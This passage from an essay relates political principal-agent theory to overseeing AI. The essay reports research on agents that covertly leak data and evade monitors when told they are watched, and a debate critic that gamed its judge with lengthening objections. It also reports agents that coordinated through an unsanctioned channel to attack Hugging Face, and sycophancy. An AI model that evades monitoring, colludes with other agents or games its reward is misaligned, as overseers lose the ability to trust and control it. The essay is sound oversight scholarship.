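| Finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. If these rates were used as *s* in the inspection example, only the rate for debate would exceed the 0.3 needed for inspection to be worthwhile. But the stronger system in these games was playing to win, so the results are more relevant to a hostile agent than to a well-meaning one that makes mistakes. Games are also a rough guide to government, where an overseer can usually take longer, ask for more documents or refuse to decide.

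Kale and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*. They tested whether AI monitors could detect agents that secretly did something harmful, such as passing on private information, during an ordinary task. With a well-designed monitoring system, weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents. Human review helped most when people checked only the cases the monitor had flagged, so that the machine did the patrolling and people responded to its alarms. However, the monitors became substantially less reliable when the agents had been told they were being monitored.

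The contrast between the two studies suggests that capability alone does not determine *s*, which also depends heavily on what the overseer can see and whether the agent knows about the inspection. A principal can design the inspection so that the overseer sees more, but keeping the agent unaware of it is harder, because a capable agent may work out that somebody is checking.

### Patrolling AI companies

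Outside inspectors have begun to patrol the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models the right aims.

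METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so *s* may be low. The main reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve, and a wider expertise gap would also make inspection harder.

The review did show the value of access to unpublished material. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

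Some members of Congress want to make this kind of access permanent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who worked there every day would be more likely to see things the company had not prepared for them, and would not have to negotiate access for each inspection. They would still need the skill to understand what they saw, and the government would have to compete with the companies to hire people who had it.

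The draft would also strengthen fire-alarm oversight by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. People who suffered harm, and their lawyers, would then have a financial reason to come forward. But they could win compensation only for harm they had noticed and could trace to a particular model. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

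## Setting rival experts against each other

A principal who cannot follow an agent's work could ask a second agent of equal skill to check it. The second agent may be no more loyal than the first, but if the two want different things, each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Outsiders who complain about an agent usually know less than it does, but a rival expert may know just as much, so this check does not obviously weaken as the gap between agents and principal grows.

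### Two advisers on one issue

In 1989 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled a legislature that hears from two committee members with opposed aims who both know what a bill would do. Under an open rule, the legislature may choose any policy. Under a closed rule, it must accept one member's proposal or keep the status quo. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested the model in a laboratory and found that even biased members improved the legislature's decisions.

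Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that a legislature can in principle learn everything from opposed members under the open rule, while there is always some loss under the closed rule. If both members lean the same way, no rule is fully efficient, but the legislature learns more from them under the closed rule.

However, full revelation on a single issue requires a threat that no sensible legislature would carry out. In the running example, the best policy lies somewhere between −10 and 10. One expert wants a policy 2 units above the best, the other wants one 2 units below, and they report at the same time. If their reports match, the legislature adopts that policy. If the first expert reports 1 and the second reports 0, one of them has lied, and the legislature needs a response that punishes the liar, whichever expert it is. If the best policy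 is 0, the first expert gains from any policy between 0 and 4. If the best policy is 1, the second gains from any policy between −3 and 1. The legislature therefore has to threaten a policy of at least 4 or at most −3, even though it has good reason to think the best policy is 0 or 1.

If two experts both want a higher policy, the legislature can adopt the lower of their two reports so that neither gains by exaggerating alone, but both gain if they exaggerate together. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines experts who report in turn, with the second knowing what the first reported. It finds that consulting two experts with the same leaning is never better than consulting one, presumably because the second has little reason to correct an exaggeration that suits them both. Consulting two opposed experts always helps, and giving them a chance for rebuttal can bring out the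 whole truth.

In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the principal can commit to an "element of surprise" in how it will respond, and it prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposed biases.

### Two advisers on two issues

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that when a decision has several dimensions, a principal can generally get two experts to reveal everything they know, however much their interests conflict with the principal's. The principal asks each expert only about matters on which that expert's interests agree with the principal's own.

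A minister has to set budgets for schools and hospitals. The best budgets are 40 million for schools and 60 million for hospitals, but only her two advisers know this. One adviser, the spender, wants 10 million more for each. The other, the schools advocate, wants to move 10 million from hospitals to schools. Each adviser's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two budgets she sets and the two he wants. The minister asks the spender only how much more hospitals need than schools, and the advocate only for the total.

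| Reports | Schools | Hospitals | Loss to the adviser who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 40 | 60 | (200 for each adviser) |
| Spender gives the difference as 24, not 20 | 38 | 62 | 208 |
| Spender gives the difference as 16 | 42 | 58 | 208 |
| Advocate gives the total as 110, not 100 | 45 | 65 | 250 |
| Advocate gives the total as 90 | 35 | 55 | 250 |

The spender wants a larger total, but he can only change how the minister divides it, and he agrees with her about the division. The advocate disagrees with her about the division but can affect only the total. The size of their biases makes no difference. Even if the spender wanted 1,000 million more for each budget, misreporting the difference by 4 would still add 8 to his loss.

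The minister needs no knowledge of schools or hospitals, so her loss is zero however uncertain she was at the start. With a single biased adviser, her loss would grow with her uncertainty.

### What the principal has to know

The minister does need to know the direction of each bias, because a mistake about direction does more harm when the bias is larger. If the spender really wanted 10 million more for schools but only 5 million more for hospitals, he would report the difference as 15 million, which would move 2.5 million from hospitals to schools. If he wanted 100 million and 50 million more, the same mistake would move 25 million.

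The two biases must also point in different directions, but not exactly opposite ones. If the second adviser wanted 10 million less for each budget, both advisers would be honest about how to divide the money, but neither would be honest about the total.

The advisers must not collude, either. Both want more for schools, so they could agree to report a difference of 10 and a total of 110. The budgets would then be 50 and 60, and each adviser's loss would fall from 200 to 100. Two advisers can gain from a deal like this whenever their biases are not exactly opposed, which is also the condition under which Battaglini's method works.

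Finally, both experts must know the same facts. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) considers experts who choose what to investigate. Checking their reports against each other can keep them honest, but the experts do as well as if they could commit in advance to publishing whatever they found. The principal may therefore get truthful reports on questions the experts chose to serve their own interests.

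Rival experts can also be harder to check against each other when only some outcomes are possible. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) describes a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, so he advises only on the military, and a right-wing analyst who wants more for the military advises only on education. If their figures add up to more than the budget, the policymaker knows that someone has lied but not who. When the analysts' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, the policymaker cannot get them to reveal everything they know.

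Full revelation is always possible, however, if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the distance between the two most different policies that could be best. For given biases, a wider range of potentially best policies therefore makes full revelation easier. But Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, finds that if the parties cannot coordinate on how to interpret each report, full revelation fails even when the range is very wide, and the principal does best with experts whose biases are small and opposite.

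In laboratory experiments, people manage only the simpler versions. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, gave participants two advisers and 129,600 possible answers. When each adviser shared the decision-maker's aim on one of the two issues, just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right and many more were close. Performance fell when the biases spanned both issues, as the spender's and the advocate's do. Decision-makers treated each issue separately, although comparing the advice across issues would have revealed the truth.

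Telling each expert which question to answer helps decision-makers a great deal. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a simpler game with four possible answers, where a guess would be right 25 percent of the time. Decision-makers chose correctly 39 percent of the time with one adviser, 48 percent with two, and 84 percent when each of the two could comment on only one dimension.

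### Debate between AI models

A principal that builds or trains its agents can reward them for winning an argument against each other, instead of looking for experts who already disagree. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a human judge who knows less than they do. In an early test, two debaters revealed information about an image to a judge with a limited view, which helped the judge classify it.

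Debate is meant to let each debater keep pointing to the weakest part of its opponent's argument until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge may have to read very little. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

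A dishonest debater might still produce an argument so tangled that an equally able opponent could not find the flaw in a reasonable time, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be wrong or not support the claim. Her opponent, Bob, can check one of those papers at random, with at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. After 16 independent picks, the chance is 99 percent.

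Judging a single paper may require a further debate, which may require another. With three such layers, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim on each attempt, so about 290 attempts would give him a 99 percent chance of reaching one. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims.

If Alice relies on exactly 50 of the 99 papers, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check them all. Li and colleagues' rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Under these rules, each debater's best strategy is honesty, whatever the other does, but Alice cannot defend a true claim if every argument for it is fragile. A case for a new drug may well survive if it rests on many separate trials, but a forecast that depends on 30 steps all being right would probably fail, even if it were correct. Li and colleagues also prove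 that no set of rules can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

### How well debate has worked

Debate can help human judges even when many of them start out misinformed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing answers. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Since there were only two answers, judges who had read a debate still did only slightly better than chance. Groups of judges who combined their views in a weighted vote reached 65.3 percent.

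Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest why results vary. They had one model solve coding and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, making judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A wider expertise gap would make it easier to find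 a critic better than the judge but harder for the judge to check what the critic says. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in Krishna and Morgan's theory rebuttal is what can bring out the whole truth.

Developers could also use debate while training a model. A model rewarded by a weaker judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at recognising correct solutions, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when it trained on the correct answers.

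But in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which also limited how clearly it could explain a real error.

### Shared errors and shared interests

In both Carro's and Kenton's experiments, the two sides were the same model. Copies may make the same mistakes, and then neither can correct the other. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, 1 percent get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent do. Greater skill does not remove the problem, because if each checker missed only 1 percent of errors, 0.01 percent would get past both with independent misses, but about 0.5 percent would with the same correlation.

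Debate could even make a shared mistake more convincing. If two copies of an AI hold the same false belief, the one assigned to defend the truth is likely to argue less persuasively, given the finding reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025).

Collusion is the other worry. Debaters gain nothing from a deal within the debate, because one's win is the other's loss. But if they also cared about what the principal did afterwards, they could still agree to support the same false answer. Keeping them apart may not prevent this, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

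A principal could use agents from different makers, which may be less likely to share errors or to recognise a common interest. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among AI judges who discussed a debate before deciding. On panels made up of a single model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. On mixed panels, the pattern reversed. However, none of the panels of AI judges was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. The comparison was also between judges, so it does not show how far debaters from different makers would share errors.

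AI makers compete for customers, but all of them might gain if governments regulated AI lightly or gave it more work. If their models favored these policies, asking a second model whether to delegate more to AI would add nothing, just as a second expert adds nothing when both are biased in the same direction.

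## Voters judging an expert agent

Voters rarely get to question rival experts. Their main power over an official is to re-elect or dismiss her, and they often have to use it before they know how her policies turned out. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who made an issue of Communist influence in the state. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university faculty, and his later writings show that he knew the law would probably be ineffective, as Snyder (2011) recounts in an article for Stanford's business school.

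The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts discussed Warren in a 2001 article on pandering. An official panders when she chooses the policy that voters think is best for them, even though she knows a different one is better.

### Why a well-meaning expert panders

Suppose voters think there is a 70 percent chance that a popular policy is right. The official knows whether it is. Getting the policy right is worth 1 to her, and re-election is worth 3. With probability *r*, voters learn before the election whether she chose correctly, and they re-elect her only if she did. If they don't learn this, they re-elect her only if she chose the popular policy.

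When the popular policy is wrong, she can expect 1 + 3*r* from doing the right thing and 3(1 − *r*) from pandering. She therefore does the right thing only if

1 + 3*r* > 3(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1/3

If *r* is 0.2, pandering is worth 2.4 to her and choosing the right policy is worth 1.6, so she always chooses the popular policy, which is right 70 percent of the time. Voters could have done as well by deciding for themselves, so her expertise is wasted. This would be true however much more she knew than they did, because *r* depends on what voters can find out. A wider expertise gap would probably lower *r*.

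Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, show that it can be rational for voters to reward officials who choose the popular policy. In their model, some officials share the voters' aims and the rest want the opposite. Suppose 60 percent share them, the popular policy is right for voters 70 percent of the time, and every official follows her own aims. An official who chose the popular policy would then have a 78 percent chance of sharing the voters' aims, compared with 39 percent for one who chose the unpopular policy and 60 percent for an unknown challenger. Voters would therefore do best to re-elect officials who chose the popular policy and replace those who didn't. But officials foresee this, so if they care enough about staying in office, they all choose the popular policy and voters learn nothing about their aims.

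With better information about results, the well-meaning official stops pandering once *r* exceeds 1/3. Once *r* exceeds 2/3, even an official with the opposite aims does what is right for voters, because she is too likely to lose her job otherwise.

News media could raise *r*, but Snyder describes work by Shotts and Scott Ashworth in which fallible media sometimes make pandering worse. Voters re-elect an official who made a popular choice unless someone proves her wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if someone proves her right. An official may therefore avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear that commentators will mistakenly condemn it. Commentators who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can leave her freer to choose that policy.

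### A laboratory election

*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) tested Maskin and Tirole's model on 110 people, mostly undergraduates, who took turns as politicians and voters. The popular policy was right 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of politicians shared the voter's aims. Voters saw which policy the politician chose but not whether it was right.

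Voters re-elected 87 percent of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55 percent of those who did not, a smaller reward for popularity than the theory predicts. Politicians also pandered much less than predicted. Those who shared the voter's aims and knew that the popular policy was wrong chose it only 19 percent of the time.

In some sessions, as in the example above, re-election was worth three times as much as getting the preferred policy, and voters were lenient enough that politicians gained nothing by pandering. In the other sessions, re-election was worth seven times as much as the policy, and a politician could expect about 150 points from pandering and 123 from doing right. Most still did right, but Woon found that pandering by well-aligned politicians rose from 11 percent in the early rounds to 25 percent in the late ones. The experiment probably understates how much practised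 agents would pander, because its subjects were students who played for a few dollars and had little time to learn, while professional politicians have usually wanted office for years.

Maskin and Tirole also cite evidence that people file more employment-discrimination charges in US states where judges must win re-election, and that consumers pay lower electricity prices in states that elect their utility regulators. Elected officials evidently respond to voters, but these findings do not show whether officials do so against their better judgement.

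### Too much accountability

In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) use the term for any case in which holding an agent to account makes her less likely to serve her principal. In one example, a transportation secretary must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. There is an even chance that the cameras are worth requiring, and an even chance that the car industry has captured the secretary, in which case she never regulates. A secretary who could not lose her job would make the right decision 75 percent of the time on average. But a president who sees her decline to regulate will conclude that she is probably captured. If a public-spirited secretary cares enough about keeping her job, she will always require the cameras, and the average will fall to 50 percent.

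An agent may behave like this even if everyone knows she shares the principal's aims, because she also wants to look competent. Gersen and Stephenson describe officials who take bold action to seem independent-minded, and others who persist with a failing policy because changing it would suggest they had been wrong.

One remedy is to make the expert harder to dismiss. Maskin and Tirole compare three arrangements over two decisions, with an election between them. If voters learn nothing about results before the election, and officials care more about office than policy, an elected official panders in the first decision and follows her own aims in the second. With a popular policy that is right 70 percent of the time, voters can expect this many right decisions out of two:

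| Who decides | 60% of officials share voters' aims | 90% share them |
|---|---|---|
| Voters themselves | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Elected official | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Official whom voters cannot dismiss | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The elected official is never the best choice here. If the subject were so obscure that voters could do no better than guess, the value in the first row would fall to 1.0, and an expert they could not dismiss would be best as long as she was more likely than not to share their aims. That threshold for giving up the right to dismiss someone is low because, in the model, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the official makes only two decisions. An expert with the wrong aims and a permanent position could do far more damage than the model allows for.

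Elections work better when officials care more about policy than about office, because voters can then infer officials' aims from their choices and remove some of the bad officials. But elected officials have less reason to study a technical question than officials whom voters cannot dismiss. In the example, knowing the truth raises a well-meaning official's chance of being right from 70 to 100 percent, which is worth 0.3 to her if voters cannot dismiss her. Suppose instead that they can, and that staying in office is worth 0.8 to her. Acting on an unpopular truth then gains her 1 but loses her 0.8, and because the truth is unpopular only 30 percent of the time, the knowledge is worth only 0.06 to her.

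Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may belong with unelected officials, but that these officials should have narrower discretion than elected ones. When participants in Woon's experiment could choose an arrangement, only 39 percent picked the official whom voters could not dismiss, although that arrangement offered them the highest expected payoff. Most of those who chose to keep elections said they were familiar with elections or had done well under them.

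### Seeing decisions and seeing results

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows that seeing an agent's decisions can leave principals worse off, even if they also see the results, though principals usually want to know both.

Prat's numbers can be applied to the manager of a public pension fund who must decide whether to sell shares before a possible crash. A crash comes half the time. Half of managers are skilled and always recognise a coming crash, but when none is coming, their evidence is no better than a coin toss. The other managers' evidence is never better than a coin toss. Managers do not know which kind they are, and they care only about seeming skilled.

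If the public sees only whether a manager was right, she does best by following her evidence, and managers are right 62.5 percent of the time. If the public also sees her trades, selling is the safe choice. After a crash, a manager who sold looks skilled and one who held looks unskilled, while without a crash both look equally good. Every manager therefore sells regardless of her evidence, so managers are right only half the time and the public learns nothing about who is skilled.

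Prat finds that visible decisions do less harm when results are easy to see, because an agent who ignores her evidence is then more likely to be caught. In politics, people often see decisions long before results. The provisions of a health reform, for example, are public immediately, but its effects take years to appear. Prat suggests that governments may be right to keep internal advice secret until they have acted, as Sweden does despite its strong freedom-of-information law.

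Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that judging an expert by results can lead to bad decisions when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 10 percent chance of failing, and an unnecessary evacuation would do a hundredth as much harm as not evacuating before a failure. She should order an evacuation. But if the public rewards her only for being right, she will leave people where they are, because that choice has a 90 percent chance of being right.

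A principal might easily record everything a much more capable agent does but rarely be able to judge the results. Prat's model shows the danger of this combination. Records are still worth checking because they can expose theft or sabotage, but the model is a reason not to reward an agent for decisions that merely look expert.

### Delegating the blame

Politicians can also avoid judgement by letting an expert decide. In *Delegation and accountability* (Fox and Jordan, 2011), legislators can set policy themselves or delegate to an expert bureaucrat, and delegating can give them plausible deniability. A legislator who votes for a weak pollution limit shows voters that he favours one. If he instead delegates to an agency he expects to set a weak limit, he can say he was deferring to its scientists. Fox and Jordan find that voters are sometimes better off when legislators have less freedom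 to delegate.

*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports experiments in which people blamed principals significantly less for acting through an intermediary, even when the intermediary had effectively no power to change the outcome. A far more expert agent would give principals a better-sounding excuse, since refusing its advice would look reckless. A minister who told an AI system exactly what to optimise might then escape blame for the result by pointing to the system's expertise.

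### Borrowing someone else's judgement

In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins argue that people can often make the same choices they would make if they knew much more, by relying on cues such as endorsements from parties, newspapers and pressure groups. A voter can sensibly follow a source that she believes knows the subject and wants what she wants. If she doubts its motives, penalties for lying and outside checks can make up for those doubts, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model of legislators and interest groups.

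Lupia had found support for this in a 1988 California ballot with five competing proposals on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. Such cues also discourage pandering. In the example with Maskin and Tirole's officials, a well-meaning official would do the right thing as long as trusted groups had slightly more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the truth in time.

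But cues lose much of their value if every source relies on the same expert. Suppose five groups each judge policies correctly 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of them is right 84 percent of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of one AI system that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 70 percent of the time. Voters who started from even odds and believed the groups were independent would be 99 percent confident in a judgment all five shared, when its actual chance of being correct was 70 percent.

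Penalties for lying would not help, because a newspaper that honestly repeats the expert's mistake has not lied. Checking helps only if the checker can find the truth without relying on the expert. The cues most likely to remain reliable are those based on information the expert did not supply, such as a patients' group's report of how long its members waited for treatment.

### AI systems trained on approval

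Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct is much like a voter who has not seen a policy's results. The assistant has a stronger incentive than the official to give the expected answer, because ratings alone don't separately reward being right. When the answer a rater expects is wrong, the true answer earns approval with probability *r* and the expected one with probability 1 − *r*, so training favours the true answer only if raters discover it more than half the time.

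AI researchers use the word sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

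In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Newer models may flatter less, but a company that competes for users still has a reason to give them answers they rate highly.

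The comparison with politicians is inexact. Warren proposed the oath knowing it was a bad idea, whereas a model can become sycophantic without wanting approval or privately disagreeing. Developers can also do things that voters cannot, such as delaying a rating until the result is known or training on problems that a computer can check.

Users can detect some sycophancy in an assistant without any expertise by asking the same question twice, claiming a different opinion each time, and seeing whether the answer changes. This test would not detect an assistant that gave everybody the same popular but mistaken answer, which is closer to what a pandering official does.

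## Collective and multiple principals

Electorates and governments contain many people who disagree, although models of elections usually treat the electorate as a single voter with one view of what is best. These people can share authority over an agent in two ways. A collective principal is a group whose members must agree before they can instruct the agent, as a city council does by voting. Multiple principals each have their own authority over the same agent. For example, the head of a federal agency may face a House committee that can summon her, a Senate committee that can investigate her and a president who can dismiss her.

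Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney drew this distinction in a 2003 article on the World Bank, whose member governments direct it mainly through a joint board. In 2006, with Mona Lyne, they argued that scholars of international organisations had often mistaken a collective principal for multiple principals.

Confusing collective principals with multiple principals leads to wrong predictions. Suppose five governments with equal votes want a development bank to spend 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 percent of its budget on the environment. If they decide by majority, the figure will be 3 percent, because at least three of them prefer it to any alternative. If the government that wants 9 percent starts to want 20, the figure stays at 3, since that government still has only one vote. The figure rises to 7 percent if the government that wants 3 starts to want 7.

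Now suppose that each government rewards the bank separately, and that the bank has no views of its own and settles on the average, 4.6 percent. A change of mind by the keenest government would raise the average to 6.8 percent, while one by the middle government would raise it only to 5.4 percent. A researcher who used the wrong model would therefore misjudge which government matters.

### When a majority has no settled preference

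The middle government decides the vote because the options lie on a line and each government prefers figures closer to its own. When options do not line up this way, there may be no option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose a city must decide what to do with a vacant site, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
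| Group 1 | Park | Housing | School |
| Group 2 | Housing | School | Park |
| Group 3 | School | Park | Housing |

A city with three equal groups of voters can build a park, housing or a school. Groups 1 and 3 prefer a park to housing, groups 1 and 2 prefer housing to a school, and groups 2 and 3 prefer a school to a park. Whatever the city builds, two-thirds of voters would rather have had something else. Political scientists call this a majority cycle.

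An official who sets the order of votes can get any result she wants. If she wants a school, she first has voters choose between a park and housing. The park wins, and the school then beats the park.

Voters who look ahead can defeat this plan. Group 1 would see that a vote for the park in the first round leads to a school, its last choice, so it would vote for housing, which would win both rounds. But an official who expected this could hold the park back until the second round and start with housing against a school. Voters would see that the park would then beat housing but lose to a school, so their first vote would in effect be between the park and a school, and the school would win. The official can therefore get her school whether or not voters look ahead, provided she knows what they want and how far ahead they look.

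In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that agenda power can be much greater when policies have several dimensions. Unless voters' preferences balance in a very unusual way, someone who controls the agenda can lead a majority from any policy to any other through a series of votes. For example, suppose three regions share 90 million, and the agency that puts proposals to them wants the money for its own headquarters. Each region votes for any proposal that gives it more than it has now.

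| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| After the second vote | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three regions end up far worse off than they began. This would fail if the regions looked ahead, because they would reject the first proposal. It also requires the agency to control every proposal and know what each region will accept. Knowing what they will accept is easy when regions care only about money, but much harder when a policy affects schools, rents and traffic at once. An agent that knew everyone's preferences in detail could find sequences of votes that an ordinary official would miss.

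Such knowledge helps even an agent that makes only one proposal, a case Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed in 1978. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, and spending will fall to 2 million if voters reject its proposal. The voter in the middle accepts any budget at least as close to her ideal as 2 million is. If her ideal is 4 million, she accepts up to 6 million, and if it is 6 million, she accepts up to 10 million.

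A board that thinks the two ideals equally likely can safely propose 6 million, since 10 million would pass only half the time and do no better on average. A voter whose ideal is 6 million then gets exactly what she wants. She benefits only because the board doesn't know her ideal. If it did, it would propose 10 million, which is no better for her than the 2 million she would get by voting no.

### What "the people's preference" could mean

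If majority preferences cycle and voters as a group have no most preferred outcome, even a loyal agent has no collective preference to follow, and nobody can measure its bias.

The agent could use another standard, such as choosing the policy with the greatest total benefit. But someone would have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and voters might disagree about that too.

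In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) discuss this problem for AI systems and distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes everyone it affects into account. They think ideal social alignment is unattainable in practice, but that it is possible to rank some outcomes for society while leaving others unranked. In the budget example, all three regions prefer the original division to the final one, so an agent that followed only unanimous preferences would still refuse to build the lavish headquarters, but it would have no guidance about the vacant site, where voters agree on nothing.

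Defenders of majority rule reply that institutions settle most of these questions. In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle showed how rules about which proposals legislators may consider, and in what order, can produce stable decisions where unrestricted voting would not. For example, the regions could vote on the headquarters budget before dividing the rest. All three would vote for zero, so the agency could gain nothing from later disagreements.

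William Riker objected that people who lose under one set of rules will try to change the rules, so the instability may return in the choice of institutions. Gerry Mackie disputed the evidence that cycles matter in practice. He re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that they were not cycles.

On the institutional view, an agent should take "the people's preference" to mean whatever a fair procedure produces, such as a statute or the result of a referendum. This works if the agent does not also control the procedure. An agent that drafts the options, decides their order and predicts the votes strongly influences the preference it is supposed to follow. The city could reduce this influence by drawing the order of votes by lot, but the result would then depend on luck.

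### Principals who can block each other

A collective principal that decides by majority can overrule its agent whenever a majority agrees on a better alternative. If there are separate principals who can each block a change, they may be unable to overrule the agent even when most of them dislike what it has done.

Suppose the House wants a policy of 2, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8, while an agency has set policy at 7. The House and Senate would both like to lower it, but the president would veto any lower policy because it would be further from 8. The president would like to raise it to 8, but the House and Senate would refuse, so the agency's policy stands.

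The same is true of any policy from 2 to 8, because moving it in either direction would hurt at least one of the three. An agency that wanted 10 would settle for 8, since all three would agree to reverse anything higher. McCubbins writes that an agency can avoid being overridden by pleasing just one chamber or the president. He adds that agencies may keep this freedom even if all the principals overcome their disadvantage in expertise. In the example, everyone can see exactly what the agency has done and knows how to change it.

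If the three decided by majority instead, they would choose 5, and the agency could not choose any other policy. The two arrangements also respond differently to disagreement. If the president began to want 20 instead of 8, a majority would still choose 5, but under the other arrangement the range of policies that nobody could overturn would widen to run from 2 to 20.

In the United States, two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. If the members whose votes would complete a two-thirds majority in each chamber preferred a policy of 6, Congress could overturn any policy above 6 without the president's consent. The agency could then keep only policies from 2 to 6.

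Drift under a single principal depends on how much effort that principal needs to reverse a decision, but with multiple principals it depends on how far apart their preferences are and can occur even when reversal takes no effort. The agent's policy expertise does not widen the range of decisions it can make without being reversed, but its knowledge of politics helps it use the full range. For example, an agency unsure whether the president wanted 7 or 8 would have to stop at 7 to be safe, while one that knew the president wanted 8 could go to 8.

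### Rewards from several principals

A principal can influence an agency without changing the law. A committee, for example, can praise an official in public or embarrass her at a hearing without anyone else's consent. When several principals each offer their own incentives to the same agent, economists call the arrangement common agency.

If the principals want different things, an agent that cares only about rewards chooses the policy that brings the largest total reward. If each principal's reward falls with the square of the distance between the policy and that principal's ideal, and all the rewards are equally strong, the total is highest at the average of the ideals. This is why the development bank settled on 4.6 percent.

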